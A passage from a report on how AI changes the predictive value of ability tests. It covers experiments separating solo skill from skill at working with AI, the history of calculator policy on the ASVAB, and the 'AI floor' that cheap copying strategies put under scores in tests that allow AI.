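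A test predicts pay less well when the return to the skill it measures falls. With one predictor, the correlation between test scores and the logarithm of wages is the return to one standard deviation of test score, divided by the standard deviation of log wages. If the standard deviation of log wages is 0.5, a return of 20% gives a correlation of 0.40, and a return of 2% gives 0.04. With a 2% return, pay would still differ for other reasons, such as seniority, professional licences, bargaining power or a law that requires a human signature. A test of reasoning would then predict almost nothing about pay, and a new test of working with AI would do no better.

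Wages could become misleading well before that point, because researchers can observe them only for people who have jobs. Deming found that scoring one standard deviation higher on the test raised the chance of full-time work by about seven percentage points in both American groups, even though the effect of scores on wages had fallen. If AI reduces the number of jobs and employers keep the ablest applicants, the people still at work will have a narrower range of scores, and this range restriction will lower the correlation between their scores and wages. The test would then look useless among employees even though it still predicted who had kept a job. Studies of AI and ability therefore also need to follow people who are out of work.

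## Is working well with AI a different ability from working well alone?

Pay data can't yet show how AI has changed the value of a tested ability, but experiments can compare what the same people achieve with and without AI. The best evidence so far suggests that working with AI is partly a separate ability. People who solve problems well alone tend to do well with AI too, but the link is only moderate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short tasks, and none of the researchers checked whether the ability to work with AI predicts later job performance.

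### The same questions with and without a chatbot

Riedl and Weidmann, whose estimates were used in the earlier examples, reanalysed answers that other researchers had collected from 667 people. The questions came from a pool of 396 multiple-choice items in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Everyone first answered three questions alone, and some people completed a second round alone. Everyone then answered further questions with a chatbot, either GPT-4o from OpenAI or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The original researchers assigned the chatbots at random and paid ten cents for each correct answer. The data contain 11,008 answers. On average, about five people answered each question alone and fifteen answered it with a chatbot.

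People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. On their own, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised a person's chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. So people gained even from a chatbot that scored lower than they did. If they had just copied Llama's answers, their scores would have fallen.

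Some participants had to give their own answer before they could use the chatbot, which shows what they did when the two disagreed. Someone who couldn't tell which answer was right and kept their own in 70% of disagreements would keep 70% of their own correct answers and adopt 30% of the chatbot's correct ones. These two rates would add up to 100% however often that person kept their own answer. The actual rates added up to 147%, so participants had some sense of whose answer was better.

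### How the model separates the two abilities

Raw scores can't separate the abilities, because some people got easier questions than others and because three answers reveal little about anyone. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Their model gives each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI:

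log odds of a correct answer alone = θ − β

log odds of a correct answer with AI = κ − (β + γ)

Here β is how hard the question is for people working alone, and γ is how much its difficulty changes when they have a chatbot. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, so 0 means a 50% chance of being right and 1 means 73%.

People working alone and people with a chatbot answered the same questions, so the model can estimate β and γ from everyone's answers. After adjusting for difficulty, it estimates a person's θ from their answers when working alone and their κ from their answers with the chatbot. When someone gave few answers, the model pulls their estimates towards the average. It also uses data from all 667 people to estimate how much each ability varies and how strongly the two correlate.

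To test whether people need separate ability scores for working alone and working with AI, Riedl and Weidmann fitted a simpler model with one ability per person. The two-ability model was clearly better at predicting answers they had held back, with a lead of 50.9 (standard error 10.2) on a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

These findings apply to the group, and the same data would be a poor basis for choosing between two applicants. The typical error in one person's estimated solo ability was 0.91, larger than the standard deviation of solo ability across people in that analysis (0.85).

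### How closely the two abilities go together

The estimated correlation between solo ability and ability to work with AI depends on the analysis.

| Analysis | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, three solo questions per person | 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| People with six solo questions | 0.64 | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| Model that also allows for practice and fatigue | 0.58 | not given |

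The true figure is probably closer to 0.6 than to 0.34. The two higher estimates use more information about what people can do alone. Another of Riedl and Weidmann's analyses points the same way. It splits ability to work with AI into a part that follows from solo ability and a part unrelated to it. This analysis produced the figures given earlier for the value of a unit of solo ability, which is roughly one standard deviation: 0.46 with AI against 1.00 alone. One standard deviation of the unrelated skill added 0.65 with AI. If s is the standard deviation of solo ability, these weights imply a correlation of:

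0.46s / √((0.46s)² + 0.65²)

Riedl and Weidmann's other analyses put s at 0.85 or 1.18, which gives a correlation of 0.52 or 0.64.

Even a correlation of 0.64 may make the two abilities look more different than they are. When people answered two separate sets of questions alone, their ability in one round correlated 0.82 with their ability in the other, after the statistical model allowed for the small number of answers. So 0.82 may be a fairer benchmark for the 0.64 than a perfect correlation, though it is a rough one because its interval runs from 0.61 to 0.98.

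For comparison, Nye and colleagues found pooled correlations of 0.28 to 0.51 among tests of number, reasoning, shapes and speed. Correcting for measurement error would raise these somewhat. Ability to work with AI therefore seems about as distinct from solo ability as those abilities are from each other. That is distinct enough to deserve its own test, but it doesn't show that the skill lies outside general mental ability. To find out, researchers would need to give the same people a broad set of conventional tests and several tasks with AI.

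The weights also show how much solo ability still matters with AI. On a question that an average person has a 50% chance of getting right in either condition, someone with one more unit of solo ability has a 73% chance alone but only a 61% chance with AI. The interval around the 0.46 weight runs from 0.24 to 0.77, so solo ability still matters with a chatbot, but almost certainly less than it does alone.

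AI also narrowed the differences between people. The variance of ability fell by 59%, from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 when they worked with AI, so the standard deviation fell by a little over a third. Part of this narrowing comes from the format of the test, as Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge. A person who already gets nearly every multiple-choice question right has little room to improve, whereas an able person doing open-ended work can keep producing something better.

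### Knowing when to trust the AI

If working with AI is partly a separate ability, knowing when to rely on the AI may be part of it. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) measured this skill directly. Ben Weidmann worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but they used different participants, tasks and kinds of AI.

The researchers asked 732 Americans to look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. For half the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and the researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but worse than the best. Participants then took a short version of Raven's matrices, which tests reasoning with abstract patterns and is much more like a conventional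 mental test than judging ages is.

The researchers calculated two measures for each person from the photographs judged without AI help. Accuracy was the share of faces the person correctly judged to be over or under 21. Calibration was how closely their average confidence matched that accuracy. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right only 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. About four in five participants were overconfident.

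Seeing the AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. For each measure, the table shows how much more accurate people were if they scored one standard deviation higher, with the other two measures held constant.

| Measure | Extra points of accuracy without AI | Extra points of accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task alone | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Calibration | 0.1 | 1.5 |
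| Raven's matrices | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Skill at the task mattered half as much with AI as without it, close to Riedl and Weidmann's figure from a very different task. Calibration made almost no difference to people working alone, but with AI it mattered nearly as much as skill at the task. Weaker performers gained more from the AI, and among people of equal skill, the better calibrated gained more. A person who had low accuracy and knew it gained nearly 10 points.

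The result for Raven's matrices, a pattern test, is the most relevant to the old tests. With accuracy and calibration held constant, it went from predicting performance modestly to barely predicting it. That drop is only just statistically significant, and the task needs little reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about jobs where people use AI to work through complicated problems.

Overconfidence hurt people most on photographs where the AI was right, because they stuck with their own guesses, while underconfidence hurt them most where it was wrong. Caplin and colleagues found that AI narrowed the accuracy gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles by 34%. They calculate that the gap would have narrowed by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the people with the most to gain from the AI were also among the worst at judging their own accuracy. They cite research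 in which less than an hour of training improved calibration. If such training carries over to work with AI, an employer might do better to teach calibration than to select for it.

It is less clear how much of this was skill. Of the people who saw the AI's estimates, 68% did worse than if they had copied them. Skill at working with this AI therefore largely meant accepting its estimates, and a selection test built the same way would reward copying.

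Riedl and Weidmann found the same problem in older data from 1,621 people who judged reviews or solved logic problems. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's answer with an explanation but couldn't talk to it. People who saw the AI's answer did better than those working alone when it was right, but worse on all 23 questions where it was wrong. On two of the three tasks, people differed almost as much in how readily they followed the AI as in their own judgement. A person who always follows the advice will look skilled when the AI makes few mistakes and unskilled when it makes many, so a score from such a test may not carry over to a job with a different AI.

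### Inferring what the AI knows

People in the chatbot study seem to have done more than choose between their own answer and the chatbot's, because they did better than they would have alone even on questions the chatbot usually got wrong. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on the ones the chatbot could solve, with a correlation of 0.80.

Riedl and Weidmann looked for an explanation in theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes and intends. Earlier research had found that it predicts how well people work in human teams. They had a language model rate each participant's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of this ability, such as telling the chatbot how much physics they knew, suggesting that it might have made a mistake, or asking it to confirm an approach. People with higher ratings did better with the chatbot, but their advantage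 when working alone was smaller and not clearly different from zero. Participants also got better replies on questions where their own messages showed more of these signs than usual.

This is a plausible lead but not strong evidence. The ratings come from the messages themselves, so they may reflect good instructions rather than any thought about what the chatbot knows. Even saying "hello" could raise the rating. When 32 people rated a sample of the conversations, individual raters agreed poorly with one another, though their averages were consistent. The 95% interval for the extra effect of these ratings with AI runs from 0.02 to 1.26, and it includes zero under some other statistical assumptions. The ratings correlated only 0.22 with the part of AI ability unrelated to solo ability, so they account for about 5% of the variation between people in that skill. An employer couldn't use a theory-of-mind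 test in place of a test of working with AI.

### When AI narrows gaps and when it widens them

In most other experiments, weaker workers also gain more from AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced and lower-skilled agents, while the most experienced gained little and sometimes gave worse service. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less formal education.

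There are exceptions, and *Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation. AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliable. The customer-support assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents and passed on what they did. AI widens gaps or does harm when users have to judge its output themselves. Entrepreneurs in Kenya had to decide which parts of open-ended business advice to act on, and the results were uneven. Consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it.

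If this is right, solo ability matters more in jobs that leave more checking to the worker. The support agent can often send the suggested reply, but the consultant has to notice when a convincing analysis is wrong, which takes knowledge of the subject and a sense of how far to trust the AI.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, report evidence for a separate skill, but it is hard to interpret. They asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to study language models for three days, some with ChatGPT and others with ordinary materials. Grades and earlier knowledge did not predict who gained most from ChatGPT, but "AI interaction competence", the ability to write clear requests and check the replies, did. However, students took the outcome exam without AI, so the study measured how well they learned, not how well they worked with AI. Because they were studying language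 models, the competence may also partly reflect knowledge of the subject. Anand and Idan also describe their measure of it inconsistently, as a self-rating in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another.

### Agents and real work tasks

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are far behind today's models, and skill with AI could matter either less or more as models improve. If an AI gets nearly every question right, everyone can score well by copying it, so skill can add little. Riedl and Weidmann expect skill with AI to matter more, at least in work that covers many kinds of task. In their data, this skill helped most on questions the chatbot tended to get right. But they are extrapolating from two older models and multiple-choice questions.

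Studies of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves, hint at what happens with stronger tools. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people wrote code with either a chatbot or a coding agent. Their earlier programming skill predicted the accuracy of their first piece of work if they used the chatbot, but not if they used the agent. It predicted how well they understood the code in both groups. When agent users then had to extend the program without the agent, they did about equally badly whatever their background. So a test of programming skill might not predict what a worker produces with an agent, but still predict how well the worker understands the code.

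Expertise still seems to affect how much people get from an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People typically decided what to do and left the agent to work out how. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work the agent did for each instruction. This is a correlation among people who chose to use the tool, and it was reported by the company that sells it.

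The best evidence that conventional tests still predict how well people work with AI comes from *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Theo Weidmann and Su, 2026). In the study, 100 university students in Zurich built small applications by describing them to an AI, without seeing the code. They also took a 16-item reasoning test, a computer science test and a writing test. Their scores correlated with the quality of their applications at 0.35 for reasoning, 0.39 for computer science and 0.29 for writing.

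The reasoning test was short and had a reliability of only about 0.63. Correcting for this, as Hunter did for noisy ratings, raises its correlation from 0.35 to about 0.44. That is well above the 0.22 that Sackett and colleagues found between ability tests and job performance in this century's studies, though a graded application is a narrower and cleaner outcome than a supervisor's rating. Students at selective universities probably also differ less in reasoning than the general population, which would lower the correlation. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, Raven's matrices had only a small effect. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since specifying an application takes planning, while judging a face takes little reasoning.

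*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of working with AI in real jobs. The researchers recruited 93 freelancers with an average of 9.6 years' experience and gave them tasks from their own occupations, such as making a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For each task, they paired the worker at random with one of five AI agents, collecting 386 sessions in all. Two AI systems graded the finished work from 0 to 100. In a check on 135 pieces of work, grades from this method correlated 0.72 with official scores.

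A good result could come from a good worker or a good agent, so Shao and colleagues borrowed a method that online games use to rate players in teams:

score = agent's skill + worker's skill + noise

The model attributes high scores to the worker if that worker gets them with several different agents, and to the agent if many different workers get them with it. Workers in the top quarter by estimated skill, working with an agent, beat that same agent working alone 74% of the time, compared with 27% for workers in the bottom quarter.

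These figures probably overstate the differences between workers. The researchers used the same sessions, only about four per worker, to estimate skill and to count wins. Someone who was merely lucky would land in the top quarter and also have more wins. It would be fairer to estimate skill from some sessions and count wins in others.

Shao and colleagues also didn't test what the workers could do without an agent, so a high score could reflect general competence at the job rather than special skill with AI. The number of messages a worker sent was unrelated to the result, but the number of recommended habits they showed when using the AI correlated with it at 0.26. Workers who said they were more familiar with language models also had higher estimated skill, with a correlation of 0.30. Among the Zurich students, however, those who used language models more often built worse applications,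 with a correlation of −0.26. Asking applicants how much they use AI is therefore a poor substitute for watching them use it. Shao and colleagues warn against using their scores to screen workers for jobs.

### What the correlation means for an employer

How much an employer loses by testing only solo ability depends on the correlation (ρ) between solo ability and ability to work with AI. The table applies the earlier formula, a + bρ, to the invented job after it has changed, when solo ability has a weight (a) of 0.1 and ability to work with AI has a weight (b) of 0.5. It assumes that both tests are free of measurement error.

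| Correlation (ρ) | Validity of solo test | Validity of test with AI | Above-average performers per 1,000 hired, solo test | Above-average performers per 1,000 hired, test with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 590 | 680 |
| 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 640 | 690 |

Switching to the test with AI would bring the employer about 90 more above-average performers per 1,000 hired if the correlation is 0.34, and about 50 more if it is 0.64. The smaller gain is still worthwhile for a large employer, but a small firm might not recover the cost of building a new test.

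The new test also has to be reliable. To match an error-free solo test in this example, it needs a reliability of 0.26 if the correlation is 0.34, and 0.55 if it is 0.64. A reliability of 0.55 is modest for a finished test, but a test with AI that gives each person only three or four tasks may not reach it.

If a job consists entirely of work with AI, solo ability has no weight of its own (a = 0), and the solo test keeps a fraction ρ (34% or 64%) of the validity of the test with AI.

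These calculations depend on b, and the experiments don't show how large b is in any real job. They show that people differ in how well they answer questions or complete tasks with AI, but the researchers didn't follow anyone into a job to see whether those differences lasted. A company could estimate both weights by giving new staff one test alone and another with AI, hiding the scores from their managers, and comparing the scores with the quality of their work a year later. If the test with AI added little to the solo test's predictions, it would not be worth using, even if the two abilities were distinct.

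## How have test makers responded to new tools, from calculators to AI?

Test makers have redesigned their tests for new tools several times, but slowly, because each redesign makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Some banned the tool, some allowed it and changed the questions, and some made skill with the tool part of what they measure. For AI, they have so far produced mostly questionnaires and quizzes. Few tests let people work with an AI, and nobody appears to have published evidence that scores on those tests predict later job performance.

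### Calculators in school tests

Examiners allowed books into exams before calculators. Open books made facts easy to look up, so examiners had to ask candidates to apply facts instead. Calculators led to a more formal redesign, according to a review by Peh and colleagues of how examiners have dealt with tools. The SAT, an admission test for many American universities, began to allow calculators in 1994. A study published the following year found that a calculator's effect on a test of mathematical reasoning varied from question to question.

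The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a regular survey of what American pupils know, sorts its mathematics questions by how useful a calculator is in answering them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | Role of the calculator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | No help | Which of these four shapes is symmetrical? |
| Neutral | Optional | Three pens cost two dollars. What do twelve cost? |
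| Active | Needed | What will $850 be worth after seven years at 4.3% interest? |

Sorting matters because a calculator changes what some questions measure. Someone who uses one for the pens problem still has to see that twelve pens cost four times as much as three, but no longer has to do the arithmetic. A test that allows calculators therefore puts more weight on choosing the right calculation, which Flynn thought American children had not become better at.

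The College Board added a no-calculator math section to the SAT in 2016 and dropped it when the test moved to computers in 2023 and 2024.

### The military's ban on calculators

The Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the entrance test for the US military, still bans calculators. More than a million applicants and high school students take it each year, and two of the four subtests used to decide whether someone may enlist test math.

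In *The Use of Calculators on the ASVAB* (2018), the Office of People Analytics, the Pentagon office responsible for the test, defends the ban on calculators with a question that asks for the square root of 27/3. Test takers have to divide 27 by 3 and then know that 9 is the square of 3. A calculator would let them get the answer without understanding either step, so the question would no longer measure what its writers intended. The office adds that some military jobs still require people to calculate by hand in the field.

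It also cites research on the SAT and the GRE, an admission test for graduate study. People who frequently used a calculator were less likely to finish in time, and some questions became harder with one. Calculators could also help stronger candidates and hold back weaker ones.

The office denies that calculators would let more people enlist. An applicant's score compares their result with those of a reference group, as in the formula z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the applicant's result and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If a calculator gives everyone three more correct answers, x and μ both rise by three and z stays the same. Only people who gain more than the average would move up, and if stronger candidates gain most, weaker ones would move down. The office would have to test a new reference group with calculators, and would then adjust the scores so that results with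 and without calculators meant the same thing.

These arguments work well against allowing calculators on the existing questions. They are weaker against a new mathematics test with its own questions and norms, which the office rejects largely because of the cost. The office gives no figure for how many jobs need hand calculation, although everyone who enlists has to take the test. It mentions a possible compromise, a test with calculators allowed in only one of two sections.

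Recruiting problems nevertheless led the Pentagon to consider allowing calculators. In August 2023, *Pentagon Set to Allow Calculator Use on Military Entrance Exam* (Beynon, 2023) reported that officials were planning the change, at a time when the Army, Navy and Air Force expected to miss their recruiting targets. One official said the Pentagon feared that lawmakers would accuse it of lowering standards. By the Office of People Analytics' reasoning, calculators could bring in more recruits only if the Pentagon left scores unadjusted, which would in effect lower the standard. The agenda for a January 2025 meeting of the Pentagon's advisory committee on testing included a "calculator study" (Federal Register, 2025). In early 2026 the test's official website still gave the reasons for the ban.

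In a Canadian experiment, Berry (2024) gave 254 military recruits a problem-solving test, some with a calculator and some without. Several questions were easier with a calculator, but scores correlated about as well with other ability tests in both groups. Evidence on whether the scores still predicted outside outcomes was mixed. Recruits who depended more on calculators did better than the others if they had one and worse if they did not. Banning calculators therefore changes who scores well, and the better rule depends on whether people will have one on the job.

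### What the military dropped and added

In 2002 the military dropped two timed subtests from the battery. Numerical Operations tested how fast people could do simple sums, and Coding Speed tested how fast they could match words with numbers using a key. The military replaced them with Assembling Objects, in which people work out how a set of parts will look when fitted together.

The recorded reasons for dropping the two timed subtests, which the military had mainly used to choose people for clerical jobs, have more to do with measurement than with office computers making them obsolete. *Evaluation of Tests of Processing Speed, Spatial Ability, and Working Memory* (Held and Carretta, 2013) reports that people got more answers right when the answer sheet changed from round bubbles to narrow rectangles, because the rectangles took less time to fill in. New computer hardware could shift the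 scores too. After each change, researchers had to run a study to put old and new scores on the same scale, a process called equating. Official ASVAB (2019), the testing programme's own account, adds that Coding Speed was open to coaching and that both subtests were among the least reliable and least valid in the battery.

A subtest with low validity can still add information that other subtests lack, as speed did in Nye and colleagues' analysis. The Navy made a similar argument and kept Coding Speed for assigning recruits to jobs.

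Held and Carretta argue that technology can make speed more important. A ship with an automated navigation system needs fewer sailors who understand the mathematics of navigation, but its designers may then expect each sailor to handle more tasks at once. They cite research linking this kind of multitasking to working memory, attention and speed in recognising simple patterns. If they are right, speed may keep its predictive value as software takes over routine tasks. They report that Coding Speed, Assembling Objects and a working-memory test called Mental Counters all improved predictions of training grades across a range of Navy jobs. However, the programme's analysts found that they could replace the combinations that included the timed subtests with other combinations without lowering average validity. Training grades are also easier to predict than job performance.

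The need for comparable scores also limits what the questions can be about. Until the early 1990s, question writers matched each new version item by item to a reference version from 1980, even in electronics, where the subject matter dates quickly. For the versions introduced in 2002, they worked from lists of topics but removed any that did not resemble the existing test, because including them would have meant testing a new reference group. Official ASVAB calls this approach "evolution" rather than "revolution". The cost of new norms helps explain the lack of change that Kato and colleagues complain about.

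Updating a test's norms can change who qualifies even when the questions stay the same. *Department of Defense Content Panel Report* (Hellerstein, Altonji and colleagues, 2022) describes how the military switched from a 1980 reference group to a 1997 one in 2004 but kept the same percentile cut-offs. Some applicants who would have qualified on the old scale no longer did, although nobody's ability had changed.

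Their panel was advising on the next cohort of the survey that economists use to compare the pay for ability across generations. It listed four tests that the military was using for some applicants or considering for the main battery:

- Coding Speed
- Mental Counters
- a test of abstract reasoning with patterns
- Cyber, a test of knowledge about networks, computer security and programming

The Cyber test is the clearest response to new kinds of work. Like the electronics subtest, it measures knowledge of a technology rather than the ability to use it. If the battery changes, the panel wants researchers to link the old and new scores, because otherwise a fall in the pay associated with high scores could come from the new test rather than the labour market.

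The Marine Corps may make a bigger change and replace the ASVAB. *Move over, ASVAB?* (Seck, 2026) describes a pilot that could lead to this, which uses almost seven years of data to compare the ASVAB with a personality test. In the Army research that Hunt summarised, aptitude tests predicted technical skill but not initiative or leadership. That finding supports using both tests more than it supports replacing one with the other.

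### Arithmetic in the new Wechsler scale

The latest Wechsler adult scale, published in 2024, no longer counts Arithmetic towards a person's overall IQ. According to the publisher Pearson's comparison, *WAIS–IV vs. WAIS-5*, the old overall score came from ten subtests and took about 70 minutes, while the new one comes from seven and takes 45. Arithmetic is now optional. In Pearson's *Ancillary Index Scores*, it counts towards a Quantitative Reasoning score, together with a subtest about balancing weights on a scale, but not towards the working-memory scores.

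Pearson went further than Harrison and colleagues, who wanted to keep Arithmetic in the overall IQ. It also added two optional tests of visual working memory, which the old subtests did not measure.

Pearson's aims for the new edition were shorter testing, up-to-date norms and scores that are easier to interpret and more useful in clinics. Its account doesn't suggest that it demoted Arithmetic because fewer people calculate at work. The supporting studies it lists compare the scale with other tests or examine groups such as people with brain injuries, dementia or reading disorders, and none concerns performance at work. Critics of school-like tests therefore can't cite the new edition as evidence that arithmetic has become less useful to employers.

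The shorter test should still measure *g* well. If every subtest correlates 0.6 with *g*, the earlier formula puts the total's correlation with *g* at 0.92 for ten subtests and 0.89 for seven.

The change can matter more for an individual. Suppose someone is average on every subtest except Arithmetic, where they score two standard deviations below average. If the test has ten equally weighted subtests that each correlate 0.6 with *g*, the standard deviation of the total is √(10 + 90 × 0.36) = 6.5, so the weak score lowers the overall result by 2 / 6.5 = 0.31 standard deviations. This person would have an IQ of about 95 with Arithmetic and 100 without it. A clinician who compared the two scores might mistake the difference for improvement.

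### Simulated software and scripted partners

For work on computers, some test makers went further and built the tools into the test. In the first round of the OECD's adult skills survey, in 2011–12, people solved problems with simulated email, spreadsheets and web pages, which the OECD called "problem solving in technology-rich environments". Using the software was part of what the test was meant to measure, so someone who could reason well but not sort a spreadsheet would get a low score. The computer also recorded each action, which gave researchers new evidence about how people worked. Peh and colleagues note that such records were informative but needed their own validation.

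In 2016 the OECD asked computer experts to judge how well AI could do the survey's tests of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. According to *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, the experts put AI at about Level 2 in all three. More than half of adults in OECD countries were at that level or below. Today's AI systems are far more capable.

The second round, in 2023, replaced the simulated office tasks with "adaptive problem solving", in which the conditions of a problem can change while a person is working on it. That skill should stay relevant longer than knowing how to use a particular kind of software. As a result of the change, the OECD can compare adults' literacy and numeracy across the two rounds but not their problem solving, because the two problem-solving tests measure different skills.

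PISA, the OECD's school survey, faced another difficulty in 2015, when it tested how well students solve problems together. A helpful partner can make a weak student look good. Medical schools had already dealt with a similar problem by training actors to present the same illness to every student. PISA used computer characters with scripted replies, so that every student who took a given task had partners who behaved the same way.

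It is harder to establish whether tests with scripted partners measure the same skill as tests with human ones. In a pilot study that Peh and colleagues cite, students solved problems about equally well with either kind of partner but got higher collaboration scores with the computer. A later comparison using the PISA tasks found comparable scores with both kinds of partner. PISA tests a different additional subject in each round and has not repeated collaboration, so its results cannot show whether students have improved at it.

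A 2026 proposal would have a language model play all of a candidate's teammates and steer the conversation towards the skills the examiner wants to observe. This could make the conversation more natural than fixed replies do, but would make it harder to test every candidate under the same conditions.

### Tests of skill with AI

AI is a harder case than any of these tools because it can often do the whole task. In most existing measures, test takers don't use AI during the test, which avoids this problem.

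| Kind | What it involves | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Experts list the skills people should have | Nothing until someone builds a test from it |
| Self-report scale | People rate their own skill | Their beliefs about their skill |
| Knowledge test | People answer questions about AI | What they know about it |
| Performance test | People do tasks with an AI | What they achieve with it, and sometimes mostly what the AI achieves |

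Frameworks for AI skills came first, and there are now many. UNESCO published one for students in 2024, and the OECD and the European Commission have produced another. Two academics, who teach their framework in courses made with an AI company, divide skill with AI into four parts: delegation (deciding what to hand over), description (explaining the task), discernment (judging the result) and diligence (taking responsibility for it). The parts are plausible, and discernment is close to the calibration that Caplin and colleagues measured in their photograph experiment. But a list cannot show whether people who are good at one part are also good at the others, or which parts matter for a job.

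PISA plans to include a test of media and AI literacy, based on ideas like these, in its 2029 round. The results should allow comparisons between countries. The test will be of little direct use to employers, because PISA measures how well school systems prepare fifteen-year-olds and does not give students individual scores.

Most existing measures of AI literacy are self-rating questionnaires. Peh and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found 16 scales, only three of which tested performance. Self-ratings measure this skill particularly poorly because part of the skill is knowing one's own limits. Most people in the photograph experiment were overconfident, and such people would rate themselves too highly.

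Knowledge tests avoid this problem because their answers are right or wrong. Researchers have developed and validated one for university students, and another, called GLAT, uses multiple-choice questions about generative AI. But someone who knows that chatbots invent facts can score well on these tests and still miss an invented fact in their own report when a deadline is close. The military's Cyber test would have the same limit if employers used it to judge how people work with computers.

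Performance tests come closer to the work itself. Examples include the chatbot study by Riedl and Weidmann and the freelancer study by Shao and colleagues, though these were research projects, not products for employers. In a study of university students, those who wrote better instructions got better answers from the model. Another project, ChatBench, found that an AI's accuracy on its own does not predict the accuracy of a person working with it, which is a reason to test the two together.

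A performance test needs many tasks, however, because doing well on one task only weakly predicts doing well on another. This finding comes from research on school performance tests, but it suggests that the freelancer study's four sessions per worker may be too few to judge an individual.

Existing tests also cover little of what people do with AI agents. A 2026 review that Peh and colleagues cite found no validated test of the full set of skills for controlling agents, which include setting an agent's scope and permissions, recovering from its errors and checking its work independently.

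Employers can already buy coding tests that let candidates use an AI assistant. These are probably the closest existing products to what critics of older tests want, but Peh and colleagues found no published validation of any of them. The ASVAB, an older military test battery, has much more evidence behind it. According to Official ASVAB's *Appropriate Uses of ASVAB Scores* (2026), its scores predict training grades, job knowledge and performance in a broad range of military jobs. That is the programme's own summary, but Hambrick and colleagues' reanalysis supports the claim about job performance.

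The coding tests may still predict performance, despite the lack of published evidence. A test of writing software with an AI assistant is a kind of work-sample test, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that work-sample tests predict performance slightly better than ability tests. But in most of the studies behind that estimate, candidates had to do the work themselves. If a coding test scores only the finished program, the earlier experiment with coding agents suggests that strong and weak programmers could get similar scores.

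## How can a test measure the person when the AI could do the task?

In a test that allows AI, a candidate can paste the task into an AI assistant and submit the reply. If that reply is good enough to pass, the candidate gets the same score as someone who briefed the assistant carefully, checked its work and fixed its mistakes. The score then measures the AI rather than the candidate.

In a field experiment with consultants who could use AI, 27% handed over their task almost entirely (MIT Sloan), and only 14% kept firm control and used the AI for selected parts of the job (Fortune, 2026). *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, and 29 of the 64 people with the chatbot pasted in some of the task text. They finished about 59 seconds faster than the other chatbot users, with no significant difference in accuracy, so pasting makes sense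 under a time limit.

Peh and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to solve this problem, using a mathematical model and simulations. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test, the SIAA Standard, on these principles. An AI assistant helped run the simulations, marked the replies and drafted the paper. Anyone can check the mathematics, but the simulations are harder to check because the company keeps its test questions secret.

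### The AI floor

Multiple-choice tests have a mild form of the same problem, since someone who knows nothing will still guess the right answer to a four-option question about one time in four. Psychometricians allow for this by setting a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer. Peh and colleagues apply the same idea to AI.

A "cheap strategy" is any method that takes little effort and none of the tested skill. Candidates might paste the task into the AI in pieces, pass each new message on to it, send its reply unchanged, or make mechanical edits to the reply. An item's AI floor, c, is the chance of passing it with the most effective cheap strategy.

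Suppose that every candidate either can or can't do the human part of an item. Those who can do it pass. Those who can't fall back on the best cheap strategy and pass with probability c. If F(θ) is the chance that a person of ability θ can do the human part, the chance of passing is:

P(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − F(θ)) × c = c + (1 − c) × F(θ)

Here θ is the ability to work with AI, whereas in Riedl and Weidmann's equations it stood for solo ability. With a floor of 0.25, someone with a 40% chance of doing the human part passes 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55% of the time. With a floor of 0.90, the same person passes 94% of the time and someone with only a 10% chance passes 91% of the time, so a large difference in skill almost disappears from the scores.

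Real candidates don't behave this neatly. They edit some parts and copy others, and sometimes fail tasks they could do. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people gave up a right answer for a wrong one on 8.6% of questions when they worked with GPT-4o, and on 12.3% with the weaker Llama model. Even a very able person's chance of passing may therefore level off below 100%, at a point that depends on the AI.

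### What the floor costs

An item separates people only if a more able person is more likely to pass it. The usual measure of how well it does this is its information, which is high when the chance of passing rises steeply with ability and low when the result is mostly luck:

information = (slope of P)² / (P × (1 − P))

An item's difficulty is the ability at which F is one half. At that point, an item with a floor has only 1 − c times the slope it would have without one. P is (1 + c)/2 instead of one half, so P × (1 − P) changes from 1/4 to (1 + c)(1 − c)/4. The share of information that the item keeps is therefore:

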